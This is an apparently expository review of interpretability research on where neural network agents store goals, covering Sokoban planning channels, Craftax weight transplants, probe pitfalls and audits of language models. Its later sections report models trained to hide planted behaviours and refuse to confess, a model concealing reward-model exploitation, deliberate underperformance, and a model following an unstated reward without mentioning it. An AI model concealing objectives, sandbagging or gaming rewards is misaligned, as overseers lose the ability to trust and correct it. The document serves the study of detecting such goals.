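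Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Probes trained on the network's activations did far better than probes trained on the raw observation. The observation shows where the boxes and targets are, but working out a route takes computation, some of which the network had already done.

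Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how the network builds such a plan. It has three layers of 32 channels, and runs all three layers three times for each move. In 59 of the 96 channels, which the paper calls path channels, a high activation on a square means that a box or the agent will later move in a certain direction from there. Suppose a target lies two squares below a box and two squares to its right. The network finds a route as follows:

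1. It marks possible moves on the squares beside the box, leading away from it, and beside the target, leading towards it.
2. A set of weights extends these marks one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Other weights let a path turn, but they are weaker, so paths tend to go straight until something blocks them.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The weights that extend a path also carry these values back along it, which erases the blocked route and lets another one develop.
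4. If the box could go down and then right, or right and then down, the two directions suppress each other on the square where the box stands. The slightly stronger route soon wins.

When the researchers removed the connections between the channels for "down" and "right", both routes stayed active, which supports the account of the last step. Clearing the path channels' memory between moves reduced the share of puzzles the agent solved by 57.6 per cent. Clearing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while clearing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

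The algorithm uses the same weights to extend paths for every box and target, on every square. The designers built in much of this reuse, since the network applies its weights across the whole grid and repeats its layers. Training still had to find weights that made the repetition useful, and four other training runs produced similar ones.

Planning also takes time. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) noticed that their agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though it lost points with every step. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments. When the researchers made the agent wait for six steps at the start, about 75 per cent of the early circles disappeared. The agent had apparently learned to accept a small penalty to get more computation.

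### Why a stored plan is not a stored goal

Edits to the Sokoban agent's plan behaved like changes to the route in a satellite navigation system, which holds both a route and a destination. Changing one turn in the route leaves the destination the same, but changing the destination changes the whole route.

Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route and a long one, and edited the agent's activations to favour the long one. They counted a trial as a success only if the agent took the long route and still solved the puzzle. Depending on the layer edited, the agent succeeded in 90 to 99 per cent of trials when the route was for walking, and in 56 to 81 per cent when it was for pushing a box. In the 2024 study, when the researchers stopped imposing a poor plan, the agent usually formed a better one and followed it. The goal that guided this recovery must have been somewhere the edits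 had not reached.

The 2024 study also tested something closer to a goal, the target that the agent would fill next. Editing it changed the agent's action as intended in 4.6 per cent of cases on average and 13.2 per cent under the most favourable scoring, compared with 49.3 and 82.5 per cent for box directions. The probe for the next target was less accurate, so it may have missed a variable that the network uses. Probes also underestimated the agent's planned movements. Edits based on a probe worked in 20.7 per cent of cases under the favourable scoring, whereas direct edits to the path channels worked in 53.2 per cent.

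However, the algorithm gives a reason to expect no such variable. It pairs a box with a target when the path from one meets the path from the other, so no step needs a separate record of which box belongs on which target.

The rule that boxes belong on targets seems to be in the weights that start a path at each target. Eight other channels mainly hold the targets' locations, much as the maze agent's channels hold the cheese's location. Changing the locations held in these channels might send a box to another square, but making the agent push boxes away from targets would probably require new weights.

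The 2025 paper goes further and describes the agent as a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for an AI that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning. On this view, activations in the path channels also serve as values, because targets raise them, obstacles lower them and the network selects the path with the strongest activations. The 2024 study found no representation of a plan's value and concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not choose between plans by comparing their values.

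If the path activations are an objective, that objective differs from the reward because it does not include the penalty of 0.1 per step. The agent prefers short routes only because short paths connect sooner. The objective would also be part of the plan, so a researcher could not easily replace one without changing the other.

### Transplanted weights in Craftax

Sokoban offers few other outcomes for an agent to pursue, and *Searching for Goals*, a blog post, describes retargeting as infeasible there. The post instead examines an agent trained on Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters to complete a series of achievements. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters and a memory of past observations, trained for a billion steps. Craftax seemed a good place to look for a small agent with a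 planner that it could point at different goals.

The researchers trained probes on the agent's activations to predict which of several likely subgoals it was pursuing. These probes were accurate, but probes trained on the raw observation did just as well, because the agent's surroundings and inventory usually make the best next step obvious. Adding the probes' directions to the activations did not make the agent pursue other subgoals. The researchers concluded that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals.

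The probe result is weak evidence for that conclusion. If the observation determines the subgoal, a probe on the observation can predict the subgoal whether or not the agent computes it. So the probes could not have distinguished an agent with a goal variable from one without. The failed edits are better evidence, but in Sokoban, edits based on probes also worked poorly even though direct edits to the right channels succeeded.

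Changing the weights worked much better. The researchers trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps with different rewards, such as points only for killing cows. They penalized changes to the weights during this training, then copied the most-changed weights into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights (0.01 to 1 per cent) was enough for the original to score as well as the retrained copy.

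The post interprets this mainly as evidence of separate learned reflexes. An agent might have one set of weights that makes it approach coal when coal is near and another that makes it attack cows. Retraining for coal would then strengthen the coal reflex without changing a general goal. The researchers support this interpretation with their finding that some sets of weights were tied to particular goals, but they found no common set that they could edit to make the agent pursue any goal they chose.

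The post also considers that the transplanted weights might evaluate actions against a goal. The results do not rule this out, since changing a goal built into a planner's weights could also redirect an agent with few changes. The small number of weights does not settle the matter either, because the penalty on changes may have concentrated them in fewer weights than training would otherwise have used. The copies could also have learned something during their fifty million extra training steps that the original never had.

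The new behaviour seems to have reused existing skills. An agent that hunts cows still has to walk, avoid danger and stay alive, and 50,000 weights are probably too few to relearn all of this. The tool test at the end of the previous section could distinguish a stronger reflex from planning, if the agent could reach the cows only with a tool it had used for other purposes. Until someone tries this, reflexes are the simpler explanation, because nothing in the post requires a planner.

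### Subgoals that nobody labelled

In the maze, Sokoban and Craftax, the agents could usually choose their next action from the current situation alone. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, studied models that had to infer a hidden goal. They recorded expert agents visiting coloured squares in a particular order, and trained models to predict each next action from the record so far. The records did not state the order, and an expert with the same squares in view might be heading for red in one record and blue in another.

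In the grid-world version, a subgoal consisted of two colours in a row, and each training task was a sequence of three subgoals drawn from four possible ones. The model was a six-layer transformer. Linear probes identified the current subgoal with 30 per cent accuracy in the early layers and about 50 per cent around the middle. Guessing among four equally common subgoals would give 25 per cent.

Probe accuracy could be 50 per cent even if the model represents subgoals well, because an expert's first steps towards a new colour may fit several subgoals, and no observer could then tell which one it is pursuing. The probes assigned more probability to the correct subgoal as later steps provided more evidence.

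To test whether they could control the model's behavior, the researchers froze the model and trained a small *controller* for each subgoal, which applied a linear change to the activations at one layer. Switching on the controllers in the right order made the model complete new tasks with a high success rate, including sequences twice as long as those in training. Controllers worked best in the middle of the network, although probes could still read the subgoals in later layers. By then, the model may already have turned the subgoal into a choice of action.

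The controllers are evidence that later layers can carry out any of several subgoals when something earlier in the network specifies which one. They do not quite show that the model's own subgoal variable plays that role, because the researchers trained each controller to produce the behaviour they wanted. A more direct test would be to copy the model's activations as it processes a record of an expert heading for blue, and insert them as it processes a record of an expert heading for red.

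A second network learned to generate controllers and when to switch between them, without being told the subgoals. Its switches matched the real changes of subgoal almost perfectly. In a simulated four-legged robot, inserting the network's internal code for a colour partway through a run raised the share of runs that reached that colour from 23 to 36 per cent. For a two-colour sequence that never occurred in training, inserting a code raised success from 10 to 24 per cent. The same code therefore carried over to new situations, but most runs still missed the chosen colour.

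Kobayashi and colleagues also varied the penalty on the weights directly, by training the grid-world models with different amounts of weight decay. They then measured how well controllers worked on new sequences. Some weight decay helped, but too much made the results worse. This fits the idea that a moderate penalty favours a common representation of the subgoal, while a strong one removes weights that the model needs. But they measured how well a controller can direct the model, not how many copies of the subgoal the model contains.

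Training the models to predict the next observation as well as the next action also helped. When this extra task had very little weight, some models failed to learn useful subgoals, though the researchers suspect this was specific to their environment.

### A language model that reads its goal

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text grid in which letters marked the agent and the goal. They told the model to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. It received the whole grid again before every move, so it never had to remember the goal.

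The model chose an optimal move 97.3 per cent of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7 per cent on 15-by-15 grids. It always did so on grids without inner walls, but only 66.6 per cent of the time in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. One would expect this consistency from an agent that is trying to reach the goal and sometimes fails because the route is difficult.

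The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the model still collected the now useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In a grid with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs.

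Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in its instructions. The instructions may also have contributed, since even when there was no door, they explained at length how keys open doors. In either case, something besides the stated goal influenced where the model went.

The researchers trained probes to identify what was in each square from the model's activations just before it began to reason in text. Nonlinear probes were right for about 70 per cent of squares, while a linear probe was right for 39.1 per cent on 11-by-11 grids. The probes placed the goal within two squares of its true location on average, even on the largest grids. After the model had reasoned, the probes' overall accuracy fell from 75 to 60 per cent, and the goal became harder to locate.

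By contrast, the next action was easier to predict after the reasoning. A separate probe predicted it correctly 41.5 per cent of the time before the reasoning and 66.5 per cent after it. Longer plans were hard to predict at either point. At best, the probe predicted the first five actions correctly in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing.

The researchers also checked the model's mistakes against the map that the probes had recovered. On average, 57.9 per cent of its poor moves would have been best moves if that map had been correct. They take this as a sign that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than the lack of a goal. Some of the agreement could be due to chance, because on an open grid two of the four moves often lead closer to the goal. The true grid also predicted the model's moves better overall than the recovered map did,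 so the map is at best a rough copy of what the model uses.

To try to redirect the model, the researchers moved the agent or the goal in a copy of the grid, recorded the activations, and inserted them into a run with the original grid. Inserting them at one layer changed the action in none of 456 runs, but inserting them at all layers always changed it.

Replacing the grid's activations at every layer is almost the same as giving the model a different grid, so the success of this edit does not show that the model has a goal variable. The failures are more informative. A language model can use its input at many layers, so an edit at one layer leaves the goal available at the others. Arghal and colleagues similarly suggest that the information is spread across layers.

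A partly hidden grid would have demanded more of the model's memory. The researchers tried one, but the model backtracked needlessly and walked into walls, so they left that setup for later work.

### The cases beside the cost predictions

These studies' results can be compared with the predictions for fixed, visible and hidden goals, although none of the studies was designed to test whether computational cost determines where an agent stores its goal.

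| Agent | Did the goal vary in training? | Was it visible at each step? | What researchers found | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Only its location, within one area | Yes | Location of the cheese in at least 11 channels | Partly redirected the agent |
| Sokoban | No, though layouts varied | Yes | A plan and the locations of targets | New route, same outcome |
| Craftax | No, but subgoals changed with the situation | Usually | No sign of goals beyond the observation | Editing activations failed; transplanting weights worked |
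| Sequence model | Yes | No | Subgoals, partly readable | Trained controllers worked well; inserted codes helped modestly |
| Language model | Unknown | Yes | A rough map that includes the goal | Worked only across all layers at once |

The sequence model comes closest to having a goal variable. It is also the only case where the same view could require different actions because the goal had changed, so this result is what we would expect from the argument about memory. But the model had access to the whole record before each action, so it may have inferred the subgoal again each time instead of storing it. There is better evidence that it reuses a value within one pass, with the middle layers computing a subgoal that later layers use to choose an action.

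The prediction that many goals favour a shared planner depends on how many goals an agent has to switch between, not on how many things it does, so Craftax need not contradict it. The rewards in Craftax never changed, and the agent's situation usually determined which achievement it should attempt next. The agent could therefore learn one large set of responses, with no need for a variable to select among goals.

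Training on Sokoban produced something very similar to a planner, although the agents had only one goal. The storage count in the previous section implied that such agents would have little use for a planner, but it assumed a single world with a fixed map. The Sokoban agents trained on 900,000 puzzles with different layouts, and storing a response for each would have taken far more than their 1.29 million parameters. This agrees with Hubinger and colleagues' argument that varied situations favour search. It also shows that search can develop without a replaceable goal, because the aim was the same in every puzzle.

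The maze agent and the language model both had their goals in their input, and in both cases the information was available in several places. A network gains little from maintaining one authoritative copy of its goal if it can read the goal from the input again. However, the two networks differ so much in size, design and training that their similarity could have other causes. The studies also used different editing methods, and the Sokoban results show how much this can matter.

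Only two of the experiments changed a relevant penalty. Kobayashi and colleagues varied weight decay, and Taufeeque and colleagues varied the penalty for waiting. When waiting lost fewer points than moving, Sokoban agents waited more and circled less, so the penalties affected how they gained time to plan. Neither experiment counted copies of a goal. The maze agent would be a convenient place to start, because researchers already know how to find its cheese channels. They could retrain it with stronger weight decay or fewer total channels and check whether it still has 11 cheese channels.

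## What the cost account implies for detecting goals

If computational cost affects where a network stores its goal, how the network was trained is a first clue to where to look. The table uses the example of a hypothetical robot that delivers parcels to warehouse shelves. It lists four ways to train the robot, where its goal would probably be in each case, and which methods would find or miss it.

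| The robot's training | Likely place of the goal | What could find it | What would probably miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It hears a new shelf number at the start of each trip | Activations | A probe, then swapping activations between trips | Inspecting the weights, which are the same on every trip |
| A screen shows the shelf number throughout the trip | The input and all the layers that read it | Changing the screen, or editing every layer at once | Editing one layer |
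| It always delivers to shelf 7 | Weights | Moving the shelf; comparing weights with a robot trained for shelf 12 | A probe |
| It learned separate habits for a few shelves | Many groups of weights | Tests in many situations; disabling habits one by one | A search for one variable that controls every trip |

These are predictions, and a real agent may fit several rows. The Sokoban agents, for example, held the locations of their targets in activations, while the rule that boxes belong on targets seemed to be in the weights.

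Behaviour alone can also be misleading about an agent's goal. Arghal and colleagues note that an agent may have the goal but fail because it lacks the ability, and that an agent with a different goal may behave well when doing so is useful to it.

When fine-tuning has put a goal in a language model's weights, Shone and Dunlap's comparison of neurons before and after training can help an auditor find the trained behaviour. The comparison requires a version of the model without that behaviour. If a goal formed gradually in ordinary training, the best substitute is an earlier checkpoint, but much else in the model will have changed since then.

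### Goals that a probe seems to find

A probe may read a goal from the activations only because the goal was in the input. If the robot's screen shows "7", the activations will probably contain a 7 even if the robot ignores the screen. Researchers can check for this by training the same probe on the raw input. In Craftax, the raw-input probe worked just as well. An even better check is to test the robot when its current input does not reveal the shelf, such as a minute after it heard the number.

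Tools that describe activations in words have the same problem. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation vector into a short text, and the other tries to reconstruct the vector from that text. The researchers used these texts to look for signs that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the texts had probably picked up the topic rather than a suspicion.

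A powerful probe can also succeed by memorizing the answers. Suppose parcels with the same barcode always go to the same shelf. A large probe could memorize which shelf goes with each barcode, even if the robot does not represent the shelf. To check for this, a researcher can assign each barcode a random colour and train the same probe to predict the colour. The robot's task does not involve these colours, so a probe that predicts them on new trips must have memorized them. If the probe scores 90 per cent on shelves and 85 per cent on colours, memorization could explain most of its success.

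*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) traces controls for memorization to Hewitt and Liang (2019). Others have measured how a probe's accuracy depends on its complexity, or trained probes to have a short description length. Sutter and colleagues write that the field never settled how powerful a probe should be.

Even a probe that passes these checks may have detected a quantity that the robot never uses, so the researcher also has to edit that quantity and see whether the robot's behaviour changes. If the quantity is the goal, several behaviours should change together. For example, changing it from shelf 7 to shelf 12 should change the robot's route, the doors it opens and where it puts the parcel down. If only the next turn changes, the researcher may have edited a planned action.

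Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The texts generated from its activations did mention the reward, but this is weak evidence by itself because the reward was also in the prompt. The researchers therefore changed "reward" to "penalty" in the texts, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference between them at one position in the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random edit.

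This is good evidence that the model's choice depended on a representation of what earns a reward, but weaker evidence of a goal variable, because the experiment measured only one behaviour. A stronger test would check whether the same edit also changes which of two tasks the model chooses, or how it rates someone else's answer.

### Mappings that can find any algorithm

Interventions have a similar weakness when researchers train the tool that makes them. If researchers do not know how a network encodes a variable, they can train a reversible *alignment map* that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between two inputs and convert the result back. Training adjusts the map until the network's answers after a swap match those of a proposed algorithm. Many researchers treat a good match on new examples as evidence that the network carries out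 the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues prove that this evidence is uninformative if the map can be arbitrarily complex. Under fairly weak assumptions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm that solves it, some map will match the two. The main assumptions are that every layer keeps different inputs distinct, that every layer has activations that lead to each possible answer, and that the network has enough units to match the algorithm's variables.

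Suppose the robot is about to turn left, and a researcher believes that it stores a shelf number and would turn right if that number were 12. To test this, the researcher uses a map to read the shelf number from the robot's activations, changes the number to 12, and converts the result back into activations. Because different inputs produce different activations, a flexible map can recover the whole input, and from that any variable the researcher has in mind. After the change, the map only has to return activations that make the remaining layers output "right". These activations may have no connection with shelf 12, so the robot can pass the test even if it has no variable for shelves.

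Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can be trained in practice. One small network had to judge whether two pairs of items were alike, meaning that the items were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The proposed algorithm checks each pair for equality and then compares the results. With linear maps, the match between the network and the algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, as if the separate results were harder to find there. With flexible maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the match was over 80 per cent.

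They then tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned to do this. Flexible maps matched the proposed algorithm to smaller models too, and they matched it perfectly to untrained models of every size. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and the match improved roughly as the model's performance did.

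Restricting the search to linear maps is therefore a useful safeguard, but it assumes that the network encodes its variables linearly. In Arghal and colleagues' language model, nonlinear probes recovered the grid much better than a linear probe did, so a linear search could miss a real variable. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible the maps should be.

Their theorem does not guarantee that a map will work on new inputs. The maps in their experiments did work on new examples, but these were of the same kind as the training examples. A stricter test would be to train a map on trips in one warehouse and test it in another with a different layout. As a baseline, researchers could fit the same kind of map to an untrained robot and to one that always goes to shelf 7. If these maps can "retarget" those robots equally well, the result is not evidence of a goal variable.

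### Goals that a search can miss

A failed search is also hard to interpret. If the robot holds four copies of the shelf number and follows the majority, changing one copy has no effect. Testing combinations quickly becomes impractical, since a network with 96 channels has 4,560 pairs of channels and 142,880 groups of three. It is easier to edit every channel that a probe can read the goal from, check that the robot changes course, and then restore the channels one at a time. But copies do not always make a goal hard to find. In the maze agent, editing one of the 11 cheese channels worked nearly as well as editing all of them.

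Measuring storage can reveal some duplication that probes miss, as it did for facts in Johnston and colleagues' models. It would not reveal extra copies of the robot's goal, because a choice among eight shelves takes only three bits. But it might reveal whether the robot stores a separate set of routes for each shelf, which takes far more space.

When a network's goal is fixed, a probe has no other goals to compare it with. If the robot ends every trip at shelf 7, a probe that always outputs 7 is right whatever the activations contain. The contrast then has to come from another network with a different goal, or from a change in the world that separates possible goals. For example, moving shelf 7 would show whether the robot goes to the shelf or to the shelf's old location.

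Researchers can also miss a goal if the network represents it in different formats. The robot might represent its destination as a position while it drives and as a number when it answers questions. A probe trained on driving would then fail to find the destination when the robot answers questions, and swapping the destination in the driving format would change the route but not the answer. The results would be the same if the robot used two unrelated variables for driving and answering. To tell these cases apart, the researcher could look for an earlier variable that, when altered, changes both the route and the answer.

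### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can measure how well a detection method works by planting something in a network and searching for it. In a 2023 talk, *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, Garriga-Alonso described building toy models with known rewards to test whether probes could find them. Garriga-Alonso said it was "very easy" to find how these models planned, but gave no success rates and had come to consider the models unrealistic. The next step was to train agents on Sokoban, where the answer was not known in advance.

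In *AuditBench*, the largest test for language models, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours resemble goals, such as making users emotionally attached or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Others are closer to habits, such as growing more cheerful as a conversation continues.

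The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training models on conversations that displayed it or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. The weaker method gave the models examples of answers that revealed nothing, and the stronger one also penalized confessions.

Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the auditor. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, ending each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

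| Tools available to the auditor | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many continuations of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many messages written in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers with a prescribed opening | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus edits to activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools use a second model to write varied prompts, and none of them looks inside the audited model. Tools that do look inside helped mainly with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessions, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points for models with the stronger training.

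In individual cases, internal tools made a large difference. One model opposed regulation of AI, but only when discussing specific laws. The auditor discovered this in one of 16 investigations with chat alone, in eight when it could also see features from the model's activations, and in 14 when another model described the activations in words. (Two of the tools that only generate prompts did slightly better, with 15.)

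Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. No tool that examined the model's internals helped to uncover this. Several of these tools used activations from 50 general prompts, which probably did not trigger the behaviour, so the activations may have contained little trace of it. Having the model write the user's messages worked in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations, depending on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor followed that clue.

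The audits also produced false positives. Models edited to be more honest often admitted to faults they did not have, and the auditor pursued these false leads. At other times the auditor had the right evidence and did not use it. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the features pointed to the format of programming contests, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code. A low success rate can therefore reflect the auditor's skill as well as the quality of the tool.

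These percentages do not measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a normal model. The auditor knew that each model had a planted behaviour, and could make ten guesses. The auditor also only had to find the behaviour, which is easier than finding the variable that controls it.

Sheshadri and colleagues describe two earlier tests with human auditors. In the first, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Three of four teams discovered the objective. In the second, teams that could only question the models failed to identify which ones were deliberately underperforming. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave the model with the concealed objective to AI auditors. Auditors that could read text generated from the model's activations found the cause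 of its behaviour more often than auditors with other tools, and could succeed without access to its training data.

A planted goal may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model. When a goal is planted by training on documents, the documents also describe the behaviour in words. This helps explain why having the model continue raw text worked in 86.6 per cent of investigations of document-trained models with the weaker concealment training. A goal that develops from rewards alone may not be described anywhere in the training data.

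The models trained on conversations and penalized for confessing may be a better guide to that case. The average success rate on those models was only 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Even this comparison is uncertain, because a model that develops a goal in ordinary training may never have learned to conceal it, which would make the goal easier to find.

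### What current tools can do

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a shift towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

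One reason for Anthropic's change is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Another is the need to find out why models have misbehaved in particular incidents. Researchers can't yet list the variables in a large model and check whether any is a goal, but they can investigate what a model was representing when it did something unexpected.

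Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language, such as Russian. The generated texts indicated that the model had inferred the user's native language well before it answered. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

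The same tool often makes false claims. When the researchers compared its texts with the passages the model had been reading, claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details. Claims that recurred at several positions in a passage were also more reliable. But such checks work only for claims about the passage, and there is no similar record of a model's goals.

Simpler tools are also improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a new version of a tool that uses a single linear map at each layer to read activations as words. In preliminary tests, it revealed intermediate variables more reliably than earlier versions. Because the map is linear, the tool avoids the most flexible mappings that Sutter and colleagues warn about. But a tool that outputs individual words may miss a goal that no single word describes.

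### An experiment on goals and cost

None of these tests varied the costs that might determine where a goal is. An experiment could do so by training small agents in mazes with changing layouts, where a sign gives the coordinates of a target square. The researchers would vary three things:

- the number of squares that serve as targets in training (1, 4, 16 or 64)
- whether the sign stays visible or disappears after the first step
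- the strength of weight decay (none, moderate or strong).

Five random starts for each of the 24 combinations would give 120 agents. Each agent would have to reach the target, predict at the start how many steps it will take, and collect a key if a locked door blocks the way. These tasks would give the target several uses within the network.

After training, the researchers would copy the activations that seem to hold the target from one run into another. If these activations form a retargetable variable, the agent should go to the new square, change its prediction to match, and collect a key only if the new route requires one. The researchers would compare these results with the effects of random edits of the same size, then repeat the test with squares that were never targets in training.

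The agents with only one target would be a control for false positives. If a method appears to find a retargetable goal in them as easily as in the other agents, the method is probably creating the effect itself.

An agent with several targets has to remember something about the current target after the sign disappears, however much computation that takes. Finding the target represented in its activations would therefore not support the cost account. A better test is whether the agent can pursue squares that were never targets during training. If a shared planner becomes worthwhile only when there are many goals, agents trained on 64 targets should do this much better than agents trained on four.

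Lippl and Lindsey's formula implies that stronger weight decay should leave the agent with fewer private copies of the target. If one copy controls the route and another controls the prediction, editing the first will change only the route. Redundant copies that all the computations use might remain, but editing one of those should partly shift every behaviour.

Two precautions would make the results easier to interpret. If all agents get the same amount of training, an agent with 64 targets gets a sixteenth as much practice on each target as an agent with four, so some agents should train for longer to equalize the practice per target. Strong weight decay may also make agents less capable, so the main comparison should include only agents that reach their training targets in, say, at least 95 per cent of runs.

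If agents with four targets handled new squares as well as agents with 64, the number of goals would not explain shared planning in these mazes. If private copies were equally common at every strength of weight decay, weight decay would not explain shared goal variables either.
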